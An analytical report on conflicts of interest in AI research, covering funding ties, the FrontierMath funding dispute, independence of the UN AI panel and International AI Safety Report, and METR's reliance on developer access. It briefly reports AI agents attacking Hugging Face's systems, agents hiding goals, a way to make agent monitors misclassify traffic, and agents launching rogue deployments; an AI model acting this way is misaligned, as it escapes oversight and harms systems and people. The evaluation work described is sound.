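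Roughly three in five papers with a tie therefore gave readers no sign of it. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The published papers disclosed none of the editors' or reviewers' ties, though reviewers may have told the journal privately.

Editors are supposed to withdraw from handling papers by their current or recent co-authors, but such papers made up 11% of those that editors with company ties handled. The researchers found no such cases among editors without company ties.

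Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) count one recent paper with a Microsoft researcher as a tie, even if the new article is about Twitter. Shared papers were the most common kind of tie, so "half of the papers had ties" doesn't mean that companies paid for half of them. Many researchers probably didn't think of a past collaboration as something to declare, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute the missing disclosures to lax habits rather than deliberate concealment.

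However, the search missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, they found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts mostly left no trace. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. That figure is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who let journals name them.

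Only 21% of the authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. But authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, so reporters looking for leading independent social media experts may find very few.

Papers with company ties received, on average, about twice as much attention as the rest. Other researchers cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, news stories, social media posts and Wikipedia articles. Companies' publicity could explain this, but so could better data or better-known authors. Whatever the reason, an official who relies on the most prominent papers will read a larger share of papers with company ties than the field as a whole produces.

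Ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that companies steer attention from their products to their users, but it could also happen if researchers who study users need more help from companies.

The researchers didn't test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favorable to those companies, or whether those conclusions were wrong. Their study is a preprint, and they haven't released the data because the people in it would be identifiable, so outsiders can't easily check the count. They disclose their own ties in unusual detail, including a paid talk at Amazon and a $50,000 Meta grant on which one of them was senior personnel.

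### Company ties in AI research

Company involvement in AI research is often visible in the author affiliations on a paper's first page. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Almost 28% had at least one author who listed a company as an employer or affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so most of the papers with company authors were joint research with universities.

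Bosten and Kleinberg call every such affiliation a conflict of interest, but they don't claim that these conflicts harmed the research. Their method also misses professors who take a company's money but list only a university. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and they suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. This would take almost no effort, though the social media study suggests that authors would leave many boxes blank.

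*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, not including NeurIPS. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers thanked a company for funding. These papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. But the correlation with funding was weak, at 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in citations.

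"Big Tech" in their title is a little misleading, because they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as Big Tech. They found that company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, by about two percentage points. But publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more, so this is poor evidence of a closed circle around the companies.

The share of company-funded papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Companies may have funded less research or published more of it on their own websites, which this method doesn't cover. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study reporting that 59% of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects had an author with financial ties to Big Tech.

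These studies count affiliations, grants and citations, but none compares a finding with the truth or with an independent repeat, so they don't show whether AI safety findings are less accurate when their authors have ties to developers. A useful test would have two teams, one with company ties and one without, separately answer the same large set of questions about released models, then check whether their answers differed in a consistent direction.

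Even that would be harder to interpret than the drug trials. A drug company wants to show that its drug works, but an AI developer can gain from either an alarming or a reassuring result. Researchers would have to decide in advance which results count as favourable to the developer.

### Is AI like tobacco?

In their 2021 conference paper *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared Big Tech's relations with universities to the tobacco industry's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite that paper in their 2026 study as evidence that companies such as Google have tried to select and cultivate friendly academics.

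The tobacco industry used several of the methods already described. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to find that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. The industry also promoted research showing that asbestos causes lung cancer, which was correct but drew attention to another industry's product. AI developers have the means to do similar things, since they fund academics, control much of the data and employ researchers who need permission to publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, said the company had fired her over a paper that criticised large language models.

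Developers can reply that they also publish findings that damage them, such as Anthropic's blackmail study and its unflattering follow-up. A cigarette company in the 1960s probably would not have published the equivalent. These publications are good evidence that developers don't suppress everything, but weaker evidence about what they leave out, because a company can publish ten embarrassing results and withhold the one that would force it to drop a product. Developers also differ in how readily they publish such findings, so Anthropic's disclosures are not a reason to trust its competitors more.

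Some research also needs the companies' help, because nobody outside a developer can study an unreleased model or its training without permission. A doctor, by contrast, could study smokers without asking a tobacco company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper. Rather than separate industry from universities completely, they want journals to enforce disclosure and editors to ask whether a company saw the results before it agreed to a study.

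The comparison with tobacco therefore helps explain how influence works, but it is a poor guide to the direction of any bias. Tobacco companies consistently played down the danger of their product. Some AI developers warn that theirs could be catastrophic, and critics suspect that talk of future disasters distracts from harm that AI does now. If the critics are right, alarming research could benefit a developer in the way that research on exercise benefits Coca-Cola, by drawing attention away from the harm its product does. Nobody has shown that this incentive has changed the findings of such research.

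### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a hidden tie in AI research concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025).

The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A contractor for Epoch complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most people had thought the questions and answers would stay entirely private. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding either. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

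According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see them and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and had asked for it before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the launch of o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits it should have done so systematically. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

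The late disclosure was wrong whether or not it affected any score. With earlier disclosure, a mathematician might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, and a reporter would have described the o3 result differently. Whether OpenAI's access made its models look better than they were is a separate question.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and that the set of problems had changed since then.

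The problems that Epoch withheld allow a better test, though only for later models. If access to solutions helped, a model should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch keeps the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved (of 237) | 42% solved (of 53) |
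| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% solved (of 28) | 55% solved (of 20) |

A sceptic would predict the gap in the first row, but the gap in the second row runs the other way, and neither is statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for OpenAI's apparent advantage runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the test can't exclude a moderate benefit from access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over several runs, including five that Epoch had kept from OpenAI. These results give no good reason to think that OpenAI cheated with those models, but they can't show what happened with o3 in December 2024, when the protected set wasn't ready.

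In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors are a much more ordinary fault than the one critics had worried about, which was who owned the answers. That worry gave them less reason to ask whether the answers were correct.

### What readers do when they learn who paid

Three experiments have tested whether doctors trust a drug trial less when they learn that a company funded it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in the quality of the methods and in whether they named the funder as a drug company, named it as the government's National Institutes of Health, or named no funder. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that the doctors could tell strong methods from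 weak ones, but that at the same level of quality they found company-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them.

However, the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post from NEJM, which published the experiment. Knowing this probably made them pay more attention to funding. The company version also gave the lead author a financial tie, according to NEJM's summary for clinicians, so the experiment can't separate distrust of the funder from distrust of the author.

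In two European experiments, researchers hid the purpose from participants and found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Adding the funder's name changed their average confidence by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.0. Adding the authors' conflicts of interest as well lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure, with an interval from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. The researchers designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so a modest loss of confidence remains possible.

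Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 among the rest. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether drug companies can influence results, the psychiatrists' average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. They didn't apply this general belief to the summary they read. They rated the trial's credibility 0.81 points lower when the new drug beat the old one.

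The American and European results may differ because of what the doctors knew about the purpose of the experiments, but the experiments also differed in country, specialty and the summaries they used. Together they suggest that a line about funding at the end of a paper has little effect on readers unless something prompts them to think about it. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that technology reporters should routinely ask scientists whether they have had industry funding or resources, which would at least make the reporters notice the answer.

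The Incidental Economist argues that it is rational to trust company-funded research less if hidden faults, such as unpublished data, are more common in it than in other research, but that nobody knows by how much. It also notes that three of the nine researchers behind Kesselheim's experiment had received money from drug companies or their trade association, but doesn't think this made the experiment less credible.

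The experiments on disclosure in AI research mostly concern disclosure of AI use, not funding. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, describes 13 earlier experiments in which people who admitted to using AI lost some of their readers' trust. Those results don't show how an official would react to a safety study funded by OpenAI. To find out, researchers could give legislators' staff the same study but vary whether the named funder is a developer, a foundation concerned about AI risk or a government agency, without revealing the purpose of the experiment.

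### Donors who worry about AI risk

A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe can shape research much as a company can, by choosing which topics and people to fund without dictating conclusions. Its grantees may later review one another's papers. A donor who funds most of a small field could influence it more than any single company could, however sincere the donor is.

Donors have less power than developers over the evidence itself. They don't own the models, can't withdraw a researcher's access to them, and have no product whose sales depend on the result. Some of the people who run these foundations have a personal or financial interest in AI companies, and evaluators' reliance on such donors raises further questions. But a donor who pays for an alarming experiment on a public model can't stop a sceptic from repeating it, as a developer could by denying access to an internal model.

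There is much less evidence on donors than on companies. The studies of social media, language processing and AI conferences looked for company ties, and Gnewuch and Ruas put charities in the same category as governments. So a paper funded by a foundation that campaigns on AI risk would count as free of industry money, and few readers would ask about the grant. In policy papers, too, critics noticed five authors' company affiliations more readily than anyone's grants. Until somebody compares donor-funded findings with others, the fair course is to disclose both kinds of money and check both kinds of study in the same way.

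Epoch AI's funding page lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, along with paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It requires full editorial independence and takes no position on whether AI progress is good or bad. The page gives the size of nearly every donation, which shows how much Epoch depends on its largest donor. It doesn't list what the developers paid, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

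## How independent are the international scientific panels on AI?

Two international groups write synthesis reports on AI for governments: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the group that produces the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report. The UN panel's report includes benchmark figures from Epoch AI, and officials who read them there may trust them more because 40 experts from around the world back the report. Both groups call themselves independent, but a panel can be independent of companies and still depend on governments or donors.

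### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). The latest edition came out on 3 February 2026, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted. Unlike the 2025 edition, it covers only risks at the frontier of AI. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel would cover such subjects.

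Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers besides the chair. None gives a frontier developer as an employer. The group includes people who disagree with one another in public, such as Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took opposite sides in the argument over "evidence-based" AI policy. It also includes Sayash Kapoor, who thinks putting a probability on an AI catastrophe is meaningless.

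Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to government nominees, 24 senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The United States, home to most frontier developers, is not among the 29. The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers make the changes they consider appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

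Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 organisations reviewed it as "civil society", a label broad enough to include NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association. Five others in this group, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, employ people who helped write the report, so they were partly reviewing their own colleagues' work.

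The list of contributors usefully gives the writers' employers but leaves out most other kinds of ties. One writer works at Epoch AI, which does paid work for four developers, and another works at Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test Claude, but the list doesn't mention either arrangement. Two writers, one of them a lead writer, are listed only as "Independent", which doesn't show who pays them or who used to. Dozens of informal reviewers are listed without employers, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

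Bengio signed both the open letter on extinction and the one on superintelligence. A strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, and the report's senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who publicly disputed the extinction letter. But journalists who cite the report should know that Bengio has the final say over its text and has taken a side on the most contested question in it.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

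The founding resolution of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40, weighing expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

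Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main job at a large American technology company. The panel's *Panel Members* lists the companies as Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Four more members help to run smaller technology firms or work for Sberbank, a Russian state bank with a large AI business. Another three founded or co-founded technology companies. In total, 11 of the 40 members have a visible company link, not counting any shares, grants or consulting work.

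The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. It doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures and has no rule on recusal.

An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. A later draft from the United Nations (2025) made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. People seldom think that money influences their own judgement, so a scientist with a few Google shares might honestly report no conflict, but would have had to report a perceived one if the adjectives had stayed. The panel's FAQ describes the duty more broadly, as covering any interest that "could create" a conflict.

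According to its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published the report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, supported the work with money or help in kind. Three people from the UN's university helped draft the report but answered to the panel on its content.

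### What the critics say

A week later, five researchers connected with Umeå University in Sweden published a critique on the website Tech Policy Press. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel asks the public to take its independence on trust. The preliminary report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture" and don't doubt the integrity of the panel's most prominent members, but they want readers to be able to check whether the panel is independent.

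They are right. The resolution calls for donations to be public "in the interest of full transparency", but a list of four names provides little transparency, since a donor who covered 5% of the budget would look the same as one who covered 80%.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement, although the panel itself describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements. In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. (Tucker and colleagues misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a different and more alarming statement.)

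The accusation is only partly fair. The panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and biological weapons. It also presents conflicting studies. One found a 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, while another found almost no effect in Denmark. But these are gaps and conflicts in the research. The panel never records that its own members interpret the evidence differently, and it would be surprising if 40 people from such different fields all agreed.

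The panel hasn't explained what counts as consensus either, and the company employees' influence depends on that. If every member must accept a sentence, any one of the four people from the big American companies could block it. If 30 of the 40 are enough, those four would need seven allies to block it.

### Whose evidence the panel uses

The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that governments mainly see the data developers choose to share. In their critique, Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them.

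The panel's claim that the length of software tasks AI agents can finish doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, a nonprofit, and most of the panel's benchmark scores come from Epoch AI. Neither organization is an AI developer, but OpenAI paid for one of the benchmarks, FrontierMath. The panel doesn't mention this when it reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. Its chart also stops in spring 2026, shortly before Epoch corrected the benchmark's faulty problems. The panel could have added a few words to each figure saying who produced it and who paid for it.

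I don't think the panel could have left out evidence from developers, because it would then have had little to tell governments about the newest systems.

The two international reports also overlap in their sources and contributors. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act before good evidence exists. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on the Safety Report as senior advisers. A reporter who writes that two international panels have reached the same conclusion may be counting one source twice.

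Tucker and colleagues are less convincing about the panel's priorities. They think the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the harm that existing systems do in much less depth, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. Yet the panel devotes whole sections to human rights, child safety, the economy, and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. They make a stronger case that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly complains that a co-chair's outlook shaped how the panel defined AI.

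The critics also disclose ties of their own. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The Omidyar Network, one of the panel's four donors, has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published the critique.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first short report on a single subject, the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

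Four days later, the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

That acknowledgement is less alarming than it sounds, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest on the assumption that some will have them. How close the ties are and what the UN did about them matter more, and published declarations would have let readers judge both.

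Ties of this kind can also be remote. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest donor, once funded OpenAI too, so everyone who works at Epoch has a tie to an OpenAI funder. So do the many safety researchers who have had grants from Coefficient Giving. A reporter could truthfully write this about a large part of the field, but readers would learn little about any one person from it.

It is also unclear which way such a tie would bias the panel. A donor with money in OpenAI might prefer a mild verdict on the Hugging Face attack, but that donor or another might fear an AI catastrophe and prefer a harsh one. The panel gave a harsh verdict, describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling".

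Microsoft, Google and Meta each employ a member of the panel. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and the other two compete with it. If the panel assessed OpenAI, readers would want to know whether those three members worked on the assessment or stood aside.

### What other advisory bodies require

Scientific advisers in other fields have dealt with company ties for much longer. Tucker and colleagues compare three bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

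The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for its own scientific panel, which advises the European Commission on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models and must publicly declare their interests.

Suppose a professor of computer science consults for OpenAI and owns shares in Google.

| Body | Who sees the declaration | What happens to the professor |
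|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a database | Both ties would be easy to look up |
| World Health Organization | Readers and participants, ahead of the work | Both ties would come out before the meeting or report |
| IPCC | A standing committee | The committee would know about both ties, but readers would not |
| AI Act's scientific panel | Anyone | The consulting would probably rule the professor out |
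| UN panel on AI | The UN | The professor could serve, and readers might learn of neither tie |
| International AI Safety Report | The contributor list gives employers only | Readers would see the name of a university |

The AI Act has good reason to set the strictest rules on panel members' ties to companies, because its panel can influence what a regulator does to a particular developer, while the two international panels only summarise research.

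The advantage of confidential declarations is that people may be franker in them, but someone has to act on what they reveal. The IPCC has a committee for that. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set one up, with rules on recusal, and to publish its members' declarations.

Journalists can't make up for missing declarations with their own research, because public records omit most company funding, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found for journal editors.

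### The case for keeping company experts

If the UN panel adopted the AI Act's rule, it would lose the four members from the big American companies and probably several others. Some of them know things that are hard to learn from outside. Maximilian Nickel, for example, leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI.

A strict rule against ties to companies would also most affect regions where companies pay for much of the research. Of the panel's eight members from African countries, one runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, one is chief executive of a small firm, and one co-founded an AI company. Excluding all three would make the panel look more independent but leave it less able to represent places that AI developers already neglect.

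The United Nations University (2025) sensibly recommended that scientific panels use the private sector's knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest, but it left open how to do this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) more specifically proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and giving companies a separate council.

The UN chose a different limit of two members per nationality or affiliation. This stops any one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't limit the industry's total share of seats, so twenty companies with two employees each could fill all 40.

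The International AI Safety Report has a better arrangement, in which developers' staff point out mistakes in the draft but people who don't work for developers decide what to write. This keeps most of the developers' knowledge and removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It would be better still if the writers published the companies' comments with their own replies, as NeurIPS does with its reviews, because readers could then see what OpenAI, for example, had asked them to change. Writers might still hope to work for a developer one day, or be paid by a donor with strong views, so they would still need to declare their interests.

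### Independence from governments

Governments, like companies, are interested parties. They want to attract AI investment and avoid blame when something goes wrong, and they are deeply involved in both panels.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, as the think tank IISD notes. The government also owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work at its AI Security Institute. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists the members of its advisory panel, who included serving officials from the French government and the European Commission. None of this gives ministers the power to change the text, and the writers have full discretion over the content, but the British government could stop paying for the staff.

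Several members of the UN panel also have government roles. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy for the Japanese cabinet, and Japan is one of the panel's donors. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and is managing director for human-centric AI at Sberbank. Ukraine raised his appointment as a possible conflict of interest and abstained from the vote. Its delegate exaggerated his role at Sberbank by referring to someone "managing a leading State-owned bank", but the concern was reasonable, and it applies to any member who advises a government that the panel might criticise.

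Tucker and colleagues ask whether governments can filter the panel's findings, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Governments don't seem to have that power here, since the panel states that it had full discretion over its report and the FAQ rules out any UN review or approval of its findings. Members must also promise not to take instructions from any government.

But governments did limit what the panel may study. The resolution confines it to non-military uses of AI, so its report doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The panel also left out the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. The report therefore omits some of the worst dangers of AI, which the members couldn't have included however honest they were.

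Limiting governments' influence over the panel had another drawback. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Almost everyone agreed that technology companies shouldn't influence it. But the negotiators couldn't settle on detailed rules, so the panel has to write its own, including those on conflicts of interest, whereas at the IPCC the member governments write them.

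Government control therefore makes the IPCC more vulnerable to politics than the UN panel but gives it firmer rules on private interests. The UN panel's members have to police one another's conflicts of interest, and they have had to work out how while writing a report in about four months.

The secretariat is another weak point. According to Oweke, governments didn't want to entrust it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, but that office now coordinates it. Tucker and colleagues call for a firewall between the office and the panel's scientific work, and for pooled funding so that nobody can link one country's money to one report.

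On the day the members were appointed, Britain asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The General Assembly can revisit the panel's terms in 2027 and could then require published declarations of interest and recusal, without giving any government a say over the findings.

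## Can evaluators who depend on developers for access be independent?

The UN panel took its figure for how fast AI agents are improving from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so by the most common test it is independent of them. But it can study an unreleased model only while the developer gives it access, which the developer can usually withdraw.

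### What an evaluator needs from a developer

Anyone can test a released model by sending it prompts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough for some of the most serious risks, because they arise inside the company long before release. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so no outside test of the released model could have caught the problem in time.

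Evaluators working inside a developer can also find faults that outsiders would be unlikely to look for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

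Work like this depends on the developer at almost every step:

1. The developer agrees to the assessment and may have to approve the individual evaluators.
2. It chooses which models, logs, documents and employees they can see. They may not know what they are missing.
3. It often provides the computing, since running AI agents for long tests is expensive.
4. It decides which confidential facts they may publish.
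5. It decides whether to invite them back.

Until recently, some developers also controlled what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. Anything an unreleased model produced was confidential, as were the contract terms, so testers needed permission even to tell readers what restrictions they had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

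OpenAI also offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the result. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but not the ordinary commercial pressure on assessors who want to be hired again.

METR avoids that pressure by relying on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR doesn't give the tokens' value in that statement. They are a convenience if METR could easily buy the same computing with donors' money, but otherwise they are a subsidy that a developer could withdraw.

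### Four companies and a silent exit

METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a good deal of confidential information. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

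METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than contracts like OpenAI's of 2025, because no company could block or rewrite the conclusions.

The companies still had some influence because they controlled evidence. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Companies removed some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and the report doesn't show where. Readers can trust that METR wrote what it believed, but some of its reasons are hidden from them.

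Any company could also leave without anyone finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Such departures could make a report misleading even if every sentence in it were accurate. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave when they see what it is likely to find. The public report would cover eight companies and find serious problems at one, or 12.5%, when the true rate among the original ten was 30%. Nothing suggests that a fifth company left METR's pilot, but under its terms, readers would not have learned of it if one had.

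METR also acknowledged that it needs "strong working relationships" with the companies and that this affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it didn't fight many redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question.

None of this requires bad faith. Suppose an evaluator cares only about informing the public. Let *b* be the benefit of publishing a claim, *V* the value of future access to the company, and *d* the amount by which the claim lowers the chance of getting that access. The evaluator does better to stay silent whenever

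*b* < *d* × *V*

If future access is worth 100 to an evaluator and a harsh remark lowers the chance of getting it by two percentage points, the evaluator will drop any remark worth less than 2 but still publish a finding worth 50. That fits METR's account, in which the omitted claims were minor. But deeper access, which makes an evaluator better informed, is also worth more to it. If the value rose to 500, the evaluator would drop any remark worth less than 10 at the same risk.

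One reader commented on the report that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring. Since then, several developers have promised to give outside evaluators access, so they now need evaluators, but they can choose which ones.

### What METR told the public about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that an evaluator who depends on developers for access can still criticise them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, disagreed with the argument but not the conclusion.

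Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

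METR published this review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have waited to review only the corrected report. METR did not lose its access over the criticism. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access". This is one case, though, and METR had agreed with Anthropic on the point that mattered most to Anthropic's business. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that concluded the developer should withdraw a model.

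METR came closer to that kind of disagreement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

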